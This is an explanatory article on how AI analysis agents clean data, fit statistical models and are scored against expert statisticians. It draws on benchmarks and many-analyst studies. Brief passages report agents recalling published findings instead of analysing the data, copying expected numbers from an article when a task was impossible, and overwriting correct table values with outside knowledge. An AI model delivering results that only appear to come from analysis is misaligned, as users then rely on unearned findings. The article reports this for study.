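# Automated Data Analysis by AI: Agreement with Expert Statisticians and Reliability from Raw Data to Report

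## How AI systems analyse data and how their results are judged

Automated data analysis is the use of software to answer a question from a dataset with little or no human work. Since about 2023, that software has increasingly been an analysis agent, a language model that writes and runs code on a dataset, reads the output and decides what to do next. Given a few files and a sentence of instruction, an agent can clean the data, fit a statistical model, draw charts and write up the findings. Agents are also cheap to run. In experiments reported in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 fitted 100 candidate models and picked one to report in about 15 minutes, for about $1.68.

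An AI system's answer is harder to judge than to produce, because most questions leave room for choices on which competent analysts differ. In many-analyst studies, independent teams test the same hypothesis on the same data and regularly reach conflicting conclusions. An agent's answer can therefore be right in more than one sense.

### The agent loop

An agent consists of a model, which produces text, and a harness, the program that runs the model's code and feeds the results back. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, describes a cycle of gathering context, acting and verifying that repeats until the task is complete. Data analysis needs only a few tools. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave their agents a command line, a file editor and a Python session that kept its variables from step to step. They stopped each run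 (one complete, independent attempt at an analysis) after 250 messages or 60 minutes.

In an invented example, a clinic wants to know whether text-message reminders reduce missed appointments. It sent reminders to a random half of 200 patients, and it has two files, one with a row per appointment and one with a row per message. The agent starts by reading the files. It lists the columns, looks at some values and counts 200 rows in the appointment file and 117 in the message file. It plans to join the files by patient number and compare the share of missed appointments with and without a reminder. It writes a dozen lines of Python, the harness runs them, and the joined table has 217 rows, although there are only 200 patients. The agent inspects the table and finds that 17 patients got two messages, so the join counted each of them twice. It revises the code to keep one row per patient, runs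 it again, gets 200 rows, computes the difference and writes its report.

If the agent had not printed the row count, the code would still have finished and produced a believable percentage. A mistake that lets the code finish and leaves the output looking plausible is called a silent error. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) lists joins of this kind, misapplied filters and unhandled missing values among the common failures that can silently invalidate a result. The agent it describes, built on GPT-5.2, answers questions such as which New York taxi routes have the largest gap between typical and worst-case travel times. When an intermediate result looks wrong, such as a query that returns zero rows, the agent investigates and tries again. An error that leaves 217 rows is harder to notice because the table looks like valid data.

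Some systems check for even less. Sun, Han and colleagues (2025), in *LAMBDA*, set out the loop as an algorithm with two roles. A "programmer" model writes code and the system executes it. If this produces an error message, an "inspector" model reads the code and the message and suggests a fix, and the programmer tries again until the code runs or the attempts run out. If they run out, a person can step in. The loop ends when there is no error message, so it would not catch the clinic's duplicated patients. The LAMBDA team accepts in its *Rejoinder to the Discussions on "LAMBDA"* (2026) that code that runs without error may still be statistically unsound.

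Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, split the work into five stages: perception (finding out what the data contain), planning, execution, verification and repair. An agent can return to any stage as often as it needs to. The paper models a run as a chain of actions and observations in which each action may change the data the next one uses. An early mistake can therefore affect the rest of the analysis. For example, once duplicated rows are in the table, every later average, model and chart is based on data that include them.

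### From statistical packages to data agents

Statistical packages such as SPSS (1968) and SAS (1976) did the arithmetic but left the decisions to the user. Later tools automated some of those decisions. Automatic exploration software produced summaries and charts, usually in a static report. Automated machine learning, or AutoML, searched for the best predictive model and its settings but, as Zhou and colleagues point out, mostly assumed that someone had already cleaned the data. ChatGPT's Advanced Data Analysis (2023) wrote code from a plain-language request and ran it on the user's file in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code cannot damage the underlying system. In *A Survey on Large Language Model-based Agents for Statistics and Data Science*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2024) distinguish such conversational systems, which a user guides turn by turn, from end-to-end systems,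 which plan and complete the whole analysis from one prompt. They class Google's Colab Data Science Agent (2025) as end-to-end, although it runs in a notebook where the user can read and edit all the code.

In late 2026, people use general coding agents to analyse data, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can work on any files in a folder, and business products that connect to a company's databases. OpenAI's *Now everyone can put data to work* (2026) introduced one of these business products, the Data agent in ChatGPT Work, on September 10. Anthropic made its business dashboard service, Claude Data, generally available on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Adds Shared Team Tools as Claude Data Leaves Beta* (2026). Researchers have mostly tested coding agents or agents they built themselves, and much less is public about the business products. Kerner (2026), in *OpenAI's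 new data agent skips a benchmark*, noted that OpenAI launched its Data agent with no published benchmark in the same week that its rival Databricks released one.

### The numbers an agent reports

Suppose that in the clinic 30 of the 100 patients without a reminder missed their appointment, compared with 18 of the 100 with one. "The effect of reminders" could mean the risk difference (18% minus 30%, or −12 percentage points), the risk ratio (18/30, or 0.60) or the odds ratio, which compares the ratios of missed to kept appointments (about 0.51). Each is a different estimand, the exact quantity that an analysis is meant to estimate, so two agents that report 0.60 and 0.51 do not disagree. To rule out such false disagreements, Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand before their agents started. For a dataset on football referees, for example, it was the adjusted difference in the probability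 of a red card between dark-skinned and light-skinned players.

A specification is one complete set of analytic choices: the sample, the variables, the model and the method of inference. One specification for the clinic uses all 200 patients, codes the outcome as 1 for missed and 0 for kept, and fits a linear regression,

missed = a + b × reminder,

where "reminder" is 1 for patients who got a text and 0 for the rest. The regression coefficient b is the change in the outcome that goes with a one-unit change in the predictor. With a single yes-or-no predictor it is simply the difference between the two groups, so b = 0.18 − 0.30 = −0.12. If the agent added age to the equation, b would become the difference between patients of the same age.

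Another 200 patients would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from sample to sample:

SE = √(0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.18 × 0.82/100) ≈ 0.060.

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from −0.237 to −0.003. If the clinic repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true value. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if reminders had no effect. The estimate is 2.01 standard errors from zero, which gives p ≈ 0.045. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when p is below 0.05, so this result is just within the threshold.

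The standard error, the confidence interval and the p-value are all calculated for a given specification. They measure uncertainty from sampling but leave out the chance that another analyst would have chosen a different specification. Miao and colleagues regard this omission as the central problem once agents can try a hundred specifications for a few dollars.

### Three standards for a right result

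In the clinic's file, 5 patients without a reminder and 9 with one cancelled on the day of the appointment. The agent above counted only patients who missed their appointment without cancelling. Another agent might count late cancellations as missed too, since the slot stays empty either way.

| What counts as missed | With reminder | Without | Difference | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
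| No-shows only | 18 of 100 | 30 of 100 | −0.12 | −0.237 to −0.003 | 0.045 |
| No-shows and late cancellations | 27 of 100 | 35 of 100 | −0.08 | −0.208 to 0.048 | 0.22 |

The verdict, the conclusion an analyst draws from the estimates, is "supported" in the first row and "not supported" in the second. Neither agent made a mistake. The clinic could have prevented the disagreement by saying in advance whether it cared about no-shows or empty slots.

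Researchers use three standards to judge whether a result is right. It can match a reference analysis, an expert's analysis of the same data. It can be defensible, meaning competent reviewers would accept it even if they would have analysed the data differently. Or it can be stable, meaning repeated runs give about the same answer. If the clinic's own statistician had counted only no-shows, the result in the second row would not match the reference but would still be defensible. If twenty runs of one agent split evenly between the two rows, every run would be defensible but the result would be unstable.

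The same splits appear in real studies. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) to reproduce 72 coefficients from a 2014 article on immigration and social policy. Even when the agents had the original code and reran it correctly, one of the 72 did not match the published significance level. The published table has a typo, with two stars beside a coefficient whose test statistic warrants only one, so any correct analysis will fail to match it.

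An agent can also match the reference without doing the analysis. In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues found some agents recalling the published findings on the football referees instead of analysing the file. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) included ten tasks that nobody could reproduce because data or code were missing. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 correctly identified all ten as impossible. When the folder also contained the original article, its accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3%, because it tended to take the expected number from the article.

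AI analyses of the same question often disagree, even when each is defensible. Bertran and colleagues kept only the 3,303 of 4,946 runs that passed an audit by another model. On a question about television news and political views, the remaining runs still disagreed about the direction of the effect. That study used older models (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and two Qwen3 models), but Miao and colleagues found a similar pattern with Sonnet 4.6 after giving agents opposing beliefs about the question. They asked reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics whether each analysis had an error serious enough to make its estimate untrustworthy. In 31 of 40 analyses, most of the reviewers found no such error, and those 31 included analyses from both sides.

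Stability is the easiest standard to check, because it only requires rerunning the analysis, but it is probably also the easiest to overrate. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) had agents test hypotheses about financial markets. 34 of 35 Codex agents measured trading volume by counting shares, while only 60 of 150 Claude agents did. Someone who reran Codex alone would see near-perfect agreement on a choice that most Claude agents did not make. In a later stage, the agents saw example analyses. The interquartile range of the estimates then shrank by 80–99% among agents using the measures on which the group was converging, mostly because agents copied the examples.

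### Measures of agreement

How often an agent agrees with a reference depends heavily on how agreement is measured. If the first row of the clinic's table is the reference and the second is the agent's answer, the agent fails on exact match, which requires the same numbers to the reported precision. It has the right sign, since both estimates are negative, but it fails on sign and significance together because only the reference has a p-value below 0.05. Its estimate falls inside the reference's confidence interval, which some researchers count as success.

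Agreement can be far lower on strict measures than on loose ones. Alizadeh and colleagues counted one of the 72 immigration coefficients as an exact match only if the significance stars, the odds ratio and the z-score (the estimate divided by its standard error) all agreed at the published precision. Working from a description of the methods, without the code, Claude Code matched less than 1% of coefficients and Codex 1.1%. When only sign and significance had to agree, the same attempts matched 68.6% for Claude Code and 77.8% for Codex. Part of the shortfall came from choices the original article didn't record, such as how to treat the code 999,996, which stood for "no answer" in the income column. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) used even looser measures to test agents that tried to reproduce social-science results without the original code. The agents got the sign right for 75%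 to 91% of estimates, depending on the set-up, and even in the worst case more than half of their estimates fell within the original 95% interval.

Scores also depend on whether they count individual tasks or whole papers. In the benchmark with the ten impossible tasks, Claude Code got 93.4% of all tasks right but reproduced 78.0% of papers, since a paper counted as reproduced only if all its tasks were correct.

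Where the question is whether an analysis is defensible, the data are usually pass-or-fail ratings, and two raters will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, where chance agreement is what they would reach if each kept their own pass rate but assigned passes at random. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse biological images, shows why this correction is needed. An expert and a judge model rated the same work and agreed on 97% of the most serious items. But the expert had failed only 8 of these 221 items, and the judge failed 4 of those 8. A judge that passed every item would have agreed with the expert 96% of the time and had a kappa of 0. The actual kappa was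 0.52. These figures are consistent with a judge that also failed three items the expert had passed, which would put chance agreement at 93.4% and give (0.968 − 0.934)/(1 − 0.934) ≈ 0.52.

When nearly everything passes, chance agreement as kappa defines it is so high that a few disagreements can lower the score sharply. Miao and colleagues therefore used Gwet's AC1, which has the same form but defines chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of items that the two raters fail. Chance agreement is then small when few items fail. In their study, an AI reviewer agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 28 of 40 analyses, for an AC1 of 0.52. On the BIABench counts, AC1 is about 0.97, while kappa is 0.52 for the same ratings. The raw count, four serious errors caught out of eight, is more informative for someone relying on the judge to catch such errors.

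## Exploring, cleaning and preparing the data

Before an agent can estimate anything, it has to turn the files it receives into one table with the right rows and columns. This takes many small decisions, few of which appear in the final report, and mistakes at this stage are often silent. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 580 runs in which the agent DS-STAR, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored zero on a benchmark task. In 405 of them, the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result and reported no problem.

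### The first look

An agent usually starts by loading a file, printing the first few rows and listing the column names. A statistician would look at the same printout and ask what one row represents, how many rows there should be and what the codes in each column mean. The answers are rarely in the first few rows and tend to be in the documentation. *LongDA* (2026), a benchmark built on data from US federal agencies, describes searching the documentation as often the main bottleneck for both people and agents.

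*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a task that used three files of hourly geomagnetic data, each with 8,760 rows and no header. By default, the usual Python function for reading tables takes the first line as column names, so it turned a row of measurements into names. When the code then merged the files, the table grew 260-fold without an error message. A crude rule caught the problem by flagging any step that multiplied the number of rows by more than five. The share of missing values in the joining column had also jumped by 45 percentage points. The error could have been spotted before the merge, because a file read this way has only 8,759 rows, one fewer than the number of hours in a 365-day year.

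### Joins and duplicates

A join matches the rows of two tables by a shared column, the key. An inner join keeps only rows that have a match in both tables. Once a join has run, an agent has little reason to check it, whereas an expert would ask whether each key value occurs only once and which rows had no match. In one task that Yan and colleagues describe, an agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side. It merged them without a pairing condition, so every row of one ranking joined every row of the other, giving 25 rows instead of five. In another task, an inner join dropped a whole year of data.

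Too many rows after a join suggest repeated keys, and too few suggest unmatched keys. Both problems can occur in the same join and offset each other in the row count, so it helps to count distinct patients or years as well. *AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents using Qwen3.5, Kimi-K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on several hundred data skills. Aligning and merging data was among the three skills with the lowest scores.

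An agent can delete repeated rows with a one-line command, but whether it should depends on what a repeated row means. In the clinic data, a repeated row may record a second text message to the same patient, so it should not be counted as another patient. In the Canadian appointment records discussed below, a second row with the same name, position and organisation is a reappointment, which the analyst wants to count. When duplicates should be removed, the code has to specify which columns define a duplicate and which copy to keep. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) lists deduplication on the wrong columns, or in the wrong order, among the coding errors that agents make after understanding the task correctly. Comparing the number of rows with the number of distinct identifiers before and after deduplication will usually expose these errors.

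### Codes for missing values

Surveys often store "no answer" as a number that no real answer could take, like the 999,996 in the immigration data. Suppose that four people report incomes of 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000 and a fifth does not answer. If the code stays in, the average is

(20,000 + 30,000 + 40,000 + 50,000 + 999,996) / 5 ≈ 228,000.

Without it, the average is 140,000 / 4 = 35,000.

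The error is easy to notice in five rows, but if 20 people out of 1,000 did not answer and the rest average 35,000, the result is about 54,300, which looks like an ordinary income. The column's maximum is still 999,996, which is why an expert looks at a column's range before its average. A code of −1 is harder to spot from the average, because with the four incomes above it gives about 28,000, and only the minimum looks odd. *Lost in the Pipeline* (2025) tested language models on preparing data in which missing values were coded in several such ways, including −1, empty text and the word "Unknown".

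Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic coding without the cloud*, measured how these codes affect later results. They gave agents 20 preparation tasks, covering 102 variables, from a British study that has followed a group of young people since age 14. The agents used eight open-weight models, all of which can run on a researcher's own computer. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, got 85.9% of the variables right. Much of the shortfall came from the coding of missing values. Among the variables it produced, the share that was correct rose from 86.2% to 94.4% when the researchers left missing values out of the comparison.

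A weaker model, Ministral 3 14B, coded a set of missing incomes as 1 instead of −1, and its script ran without warnings. In the correct data, people who had been in paid work at 19 had incomes at 32 that were £38.64 lower than other people's, with a 95% interval of about £12 to £64 lower. In the model's data, their incomes were £10.60 higher, and the interval included zero. Checking the share of missing incomes could reveal this error, because it would be unusual for everybody to answer a survey question about income. Gemma's data reproduced the correct coefficients in all the researchers' regressions.

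### Outliers and exclusions

A value far from the rest may be a typing error, a code or an unusual person. An expert asks whether it is impossible or only rare, and looks at the other columns in the row before changing anything. It is not clear that language models do this better than simple rules. Fadlallah (2026), in *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference*, planted errors in financial, clinical and environmental data and compared seven set-ups. The measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged values that were errors (precision) with the share of errors flagged (recall):

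F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A fixed set of profiling rules with no language model scored 0.561. The best set-up with a language model, which was also the most cautious and made no direct repairs, scored 0.421.

Agents often respond to flawed data by deleting it. In *RADAR*, a Google benchmark of flawed tables, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) noticed that models with access to code would apply generic routines, such as dropping every row with a missing value, without necessarily working out what was wrong. o4-mini got 67.6% of answers right when dropping rows was the correct repair, but only 44.8% when it had to work out the correct value from other rows or columns, such as a missing body mass index from height and weight.

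Exclusions determine who is included in the analysis, and agents seem to get them wrong more often than anything else at this stage. In the audit by Yan and colleagues, a wrong scope or selection was the most common silent error, affecting 17.6% of DS-STAR's delivered results. Their own system, which adds automatic checks on each operation, cut errors in transforming data from 12.4% to 3.7%, but selection errors only from 17.6% to 15.6%. This is probably because a program can count the rows before and after a join, but those counts don't show which patients the question was about.

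*Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes errors such as defining a group of patients by visit date instead of diagnosis date, or reporting that trial accounts were left out when the query had included them. An analysis of eye-clinic data also defined its cohort incorrectly, and published papers sometimes don't document how they chose their samples. An expert would ask for the number of rows removed at each exclusion, with the reason, and check that the numbers add up.

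An agent may accurately record a change to the data and still alter what the data mean. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that lost access to one configuration of a climate model halfway through an analysis. It substituted another configuration and recorded the change correctly, but the substitution changed what the set of simulations represented.

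### Derived variables

Agents also calculate new columns from old ones. An expert doing this asks which definition applies, what the units are and what happens when an input is missing. In the tests by Nixon and colleagues, most models could calculate variables with a near-universal definition, such as body mass index. Household income, which depends on the survey's own codes and rules, was fully correct in less than 30% of all runs, and no model ever completed housing tenure, although the instructions gave the rules for both.

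Missing inputs can easily make a total wrong. For example, household income may be calculated by adding wages, benefits and pensions. The standard Python function for summing a row skips missing values, so a family that did not report its wages looks poor. A sign of this error would be 10% of wages missing but no missing household incomes.

Some errors are hard to spot in the results. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe an evaluation in which an agent calculated the water balance of large river basins without weighting each grid cell by how much of it is land. Its values were within a few per cent of the reference, and the figure looked fine. The agent had the necessary description of the data, and its script had located the variable for cell area. When the evaluators restricted the same models to a catalogue of validated tools, the share of tasks solved at the first attempt rose from about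 5% to 82%, although there were only seven tasks.

### The New Brunswick appointments

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, followed these choices through a whole analysis in a study dated February 2026. The data were 3,718 public appointments to 43 organisations in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, with one file for each year from 2013 to 2024. The question was how the rate of reappointment differed between departments and changed over time. The models had to complete five steps, described much as a manager might describe them to a junior analyst:

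1. Combine the 12 files.
2. Sort the records and mark a record as a reappointment if the same person, position and organisation have appeared before.
3. Count appointments and reappointments for each organisation in each year, and calculate the rate.
4. Regress the reappointment rate on the number of appointments.
5. Draw a scatter plot with the regression line.

The six models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, and Gemini Flash 3 and Pro 3. Each got the task both in one prompt and in five successive prompts, at four settings of temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words. GPT-5-mini allows only its default temperature, so all its attempts used that. Ten attempts at each combination made 480 in total (6 × 2 × 4 × 10). The models wrote their code once and could not look at the output and try again, so they were not working as agents.

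When given the task in one prompt, most models had a high completion rate, meaning their code usually ran and produced the expected files. The rate was lower when the task was split into five prompts, because a failure at one step stopped all the later ones. Gemini Flash 3 completed every attempt with one prompt but none with five, because it always failed at step 2 due to a file path problem. The files nearly always had the right columns, data types and ranges of values.

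Agreement with a human analyst was much less reliable. Cui and Alexander counted a step as agreeing only if the output was identical after rounding, and they excluded attempts that did not complete the step. Agreement was lowest for matching (step 2) and aggregation (step 3). It was higher for the regression and the plot, although for the plot they checked only that an image file existed. The size of the output probably explains part of the difference. Matching produces a row for every appointment, and one different row is enough to fail, whereas the regression produces a handful of numbers.

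The instructions were also less specific at steps 2 and 3. The prompt told the models to sort by name, position, organisation, year and the existing reappointment flag, and then to set the flag to "true" for any combination that had appeared before. A person might have two records for the same post in the same year, only one of them already flagged. The code then counts one reappointment if the unflagged record comes first, but two if the flagged record does, because it flags the other record as well. The result therefore depends on how the script breaks ties, and Cui and Alexander found that different sorts changed which records counted as the first.

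Where the models' reappointment rates differed from the analyst's, they were almost always lower. Interpreting the instruction as a request to rebuild the flag from scratch would lower the rates, because the script would count each person's first appearance in the files as a new appointment, even if that person was already serving before 2013 and the record is a reappointment.

Step 3 involved missing values, as about 1.5% of the records (some 56 appointments) have no organisation recorded. Python's standard grouping command drops such rows by default, so whether the analysis includes them depends on a setting not specified in the prompt.

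All of this affects the regression, where each point is one organisation in one year. In an invented example, a department made 10 appointments in 2015, 2 of them reappointments, and 20 in 2018, 5 of them reappointments. The rates are 20% and 25%, so the line slopes upward. If a faulty sort puts one person's 2018 record before their 2015 record, the analysis counts their reappointment in 2015 instead of 2018. The rates become 30% and 20%, and the line slopes downward.

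The slopes in the study varied in sign as well as size. They fell into clusters, which suggests that the models prepared the data in a few distinct ways. Most attempts still agreed with the human analysis that there was no significant relationship, with a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) near zero. With five prompts, the t-statistic always stayed between −2 and 2, but a few of the one-prompt attempts would have led a reader to conclude that the relationship was significant. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation.

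The study used one dataset and one human analyst, and Cui and Alexander do not claim that every different answer is wrong. An agent with access to its own output would probably have fixed the file path, but it would have been less likely to detect the sort order problem, which raises no error.

### Benchmarks on flawed data

Most tests of data cleaning start from a clean table and plant errors in it, so that the right answer is known. Gu and colleagues used this method for 53 questions about real data, planting five kinds of error in at most a tenth of the rows. They told the models to watch for all five. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers from models that could run code.

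| Model | Clean table | Missing data | Bad values (such as −1 or 9999) | Outliers | Mixed formats | Contradictory columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 83.3 | 79.2 | 41.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9 | 73.6 | 54.7 | 64.6 | 73.6 | 44.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.1 | 37.7 | 41.5 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 30.4 |

Contradictions, such as a taxi ride that ends before it starts, were the hardest for all three, probably because no single column looks wrong.

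Those models are from 2025. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026) tested much newer ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol, to find out whether they repair a table using the evidence in it or prior knowledge. In public benchmark tables about hospitals and films, Yang, Zhang and colleagues replaced the real names with invented ones and left the errors in the same places. On the columns that identify a hospital, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 score for repairs fell from 0.94 with real names to 0.71 with names made of English words and 0.62 with meaningless syllables. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score fell from 0.88 to 0.50 and 0.16 across the same three conditions.

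Some of this loss is unavoidable, since nobody can restore a damaged digit in a random phone number, but the film years could often be inferred from the data. In 190 rows, the year column held three consecutive years, and the middle one was correct 88% of the time. These candidates stayed the same after the renaming, yet DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy fell from 91% to 18%.

A model's outside knowledge can also lead it to overwrite correct data. The researchers assigned a false director to each of 57 well-known films and treated it as the correct value. Under an ordinary cleaning prompt, the four commercial models replaced between 68% and 100% of these values with the real director. When the prompt told them to trust the table over outside knowledge, GPT-6.1 Sol changed none, but Qwen3.8-Max still changed 23. Analysts whose records differ from public knowledge for a good reason should probably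 include that instruction and still check the cells.

These models edited cells directly, 20 rows at a time, with their reasoning switched off or set low. Analysis agents write code instead, which seems to help. In a system called TabClean, DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes cleaning programs for the whole table. TabClean scored at least 0.96 on the hospital data whatever the names were. In that data, other rows about the same hospital often contain the value that a damaged row has lost. TabClean scored close to zero on the film data, where the missing information is not in the table.

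The answer keys are sometimes wrong too. In Rayyan, a widely used table of medical articles, a spreadsheet seems to have corrupted dates in the answer key, changing 1/1/13 to 1/13/01. Yang and colleagues checked a sample against the PubMed database and estimated that about 95% of the key's corrections failed their checks. Of the TabClean repairs scored as correct on this table, 94% reproduced the faulty date conversion.

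Broader benchmarks cover the whole path from raw files to an answer. KramaBench has 104 tasks on collections of mixed files from six fields, and human experts score 0.768 on it. Yan and colleagues' system scored 0.738 and DS-STAR scored 0.530 when both used GPT-5.6 Luna, so the harness made a large difference. AgenticDataBench has 344 tasks from 15 domains, with about 490 megabytes of data per task. The best combination that Sun and colleagues tested on it, Codex with Kimi-K2.5, scored 48.8%. The narrower *SleuthBench* (2026) hides signals in six tables of 1,000 rows and words each question once for data scientists and once for business users. It was still challenging for models with a Python tool.

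### Agents as exploratory analysts

Exploratory analysis means looking for patterns before there is a definite hypothesis to test. Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues (2026), in *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents*, tested agents on this task with a simulated supply chain in which some suppliers delivered poor batches of certain products. No column recorded quality, so the agent had to work out from deliveries, orders and sales which supplier-product pairs were at fault. The score was the Jaccard index, the number of pairs in both the agent's answer and the true answer divided by the number in either. If four pairs are at fault and an agent names four, three of them correctly, it scores 3/5 = 0.6.

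The May 2026 study tested 15 combinations of model and reasoning effort. Each ran five times on each of four versions of the task, for a total of 300 runs, and the mean score was 0.356. GPT-5.4 at extra-high effort scored highest by a wide margin (0.875), followed by GPT-5.2 at extra-high effort (0.650) and Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort (0.499).

Identical runs often gave very different answers. The coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean, averaged 0.12 for GPT-5.4 at extra-high effort and 0.37 for GPT-5.2. For Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort it was 2.0, the highest value possible with five runs, because on every version of the task one run scored above zero and the other four scored zero.

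To combine quality and consistency, they proposed a measure called business utility:

utility = mean score × e^(−2.25 × CV^0.88).

A CV of 0.5 would cut a model's score by about 70%. On this measure GPT-5.4 stays first with 0.695, but Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort (0.353) overtakes GPT-5.2 (0.282) because its runs varied less. The two constants come from psychological research on how people weigh losses. A business has no particular reason to discount unreliable analysis at that rate, so the mean and the CV are more useful separately.

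Some runs got perfect scores, so the variation did not come from an impossible task. A clearer prompt did not help, with an average score of 0.394 compared with 0.409 without it. A weaker signal in the data lowered the average to 0.225. More reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4's score from 0.373 to 0.875, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse at high effort (0.343) than at low (0.460). With only five runs per version, that last difference could easily be chance.

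## Choosing and fitting the statistical model

Once the table is ready, fitting a model takes a line or two of code. The software nearly always returns a coefficient and a p-value, whether or not the model suits the question. Most of a statistician's work at this stage goes into decisions such as what to estimate, which variables to adjust for and how to allow for the other analyses tried.

### The estimand

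When a researcher asks an agent whether a minimum wage affected employment without specifying a population, the agent has to choose one. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) describe a hypothetical agent choosing between teenagers and adults. Either choice is defensible. Teenagers are more likely to earn the minimum wage, so an effect should be easier to find among them, while adults make up most of the workforce. But the agent will usually look at the data before it decides. If it reports on teenagers because their estimate was larger, the p-value is misleading even when the code is correct and the report describes the analysis accurately.

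A causal question also needs an identification strategy, an argument for why a comparison between groups reveals the effect of the treatment rather than a pre-existing difference. *InterveneBench* (2026), a benchmark on the design of causal studies, stresses that each strategy has its own assumptions to test. Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated one, and assumes that the two would have moved in parallel without the treatment. A regression discontinuity design compares people just above and just below a cutoff, such as an income limit for a benefit, and assumes that they are otherwise alike.

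*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) grades an agent's strategy separately from its estimate, because checking only the final number would not show whether the agent made an arithmetic mistake while following a sound strategy or correctly carried out a useless comparison.

### The test or model family

For a yes-or-no outcome such as a missed appointment, the usual options are linear and logistic regression. Linear regression gives a difference in percentage points, which is easy to read, but it can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. Logistic regression avoids that but reports odds ratios, which readers often mistake for risk ratios. For an amount, such as the cost of treatment, a t-test compares averages and a rank test compares the order of the values. The rank test is less sensitive to a few extreme bills, but a hospital that has to pay them probably cares about the average, so the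 t-test is more useful there.

Language models can usually describe these trade-offs. In an analysis of their errors, *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) found the wrong method or formula in 37.7% of predictive tasks and 23.0% of inferential ones. It attributed the errors more to misapplied knowledge than to missing knowledge.

*StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models' statistical skill with 404 questions on 18 topics. The models could call 35 ready-made statistical functions. GPT-5.1 answered 68.6% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 66.3%, both models from late 2025. The table shows some of the topics most relevant to choosing a statistical model.

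| Topic | Questions | GPT-5.1 (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonparametric (mostly rank-based) methods | 30 | 73.3 | 86.7 |
| Causal inference | 30 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Regression | 20 | 70.0 | 75.0 |
| Multiple comparisons | 30 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Generalised linear models | 25 | 68.0 | 72.0 |
| Checking a distribution | 30 | 56.7 | 33.3 |
| Confidence intervals | 11 | 54.5 | 45.5 |
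| Comparing variances | 20 | 45.0 | 45.0 |

With so few questions per topic, differences of ten points mean little. The overall scores are also hard to interpret, because the test is harder than ordinary work. To guard against memorised answers, the team rewrote questions that two older models got right, and mostly kept the rewritten versions that at least one of the two then got wrong.

Every model did worse on practical questions, which came with a dataset and required a function call, than on questions of principle. One model, for example, ran an outlier detector when the task needed a test of variances. Zhu and colleagues looked at 38 questions that DeepSeek-V3 got wrong and Qwen2.5-72B got right, and classed 74% of the errors as statistical, such as a wrong test or a misread p-value. They conclude that the models differ mainly in statistical ability. But DeepSeek-V3's score on the 198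 practical questions rose from 53.5% to 85.4% when it ran in a different harness, CrewAI. Changing the harness does not add to a model's knowledge of statistics, so many of its earlier failures were probably failures to apply what it knew.

### Covariates

In a randomised study like the clinic's, the two groups differ only by chance, so an analyst does not need covariates to remove bias, but they can make the estimate more precise. If age and past attendance explain 20% of the variation in missed appointments, adjusting for them cuts the standard error by about a tenth. The drawback is that each optional covariate gives the analyst another specification to try.

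Without randomisation, leaving out a covariate can make a treatment that does nothing appear to have an effect. Suppose that young patients miss 40% of their appointments and older ones 20%, and that reminders do nothing. If 80 of the 100 patients who get reminders are young, that group misses 36% of its appointments on average. If only 20 of the 100 patients without reminders are young, that group misses 24%. Reminders then seem to raise the rate of missed appointments by 12 percentage points, but the difference disappears when the analyst compares patients of the same age.

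Adjusting for every available column would be a mistake, however. If reminders work by prompting patients to confirm, adjusting for confirmation removes the effect the clinic wants to measure. The analyst cannot tell from the numbers alone that age is suitable for adjustment and confirmation is not, and has to know which came before the reminder and which came after.

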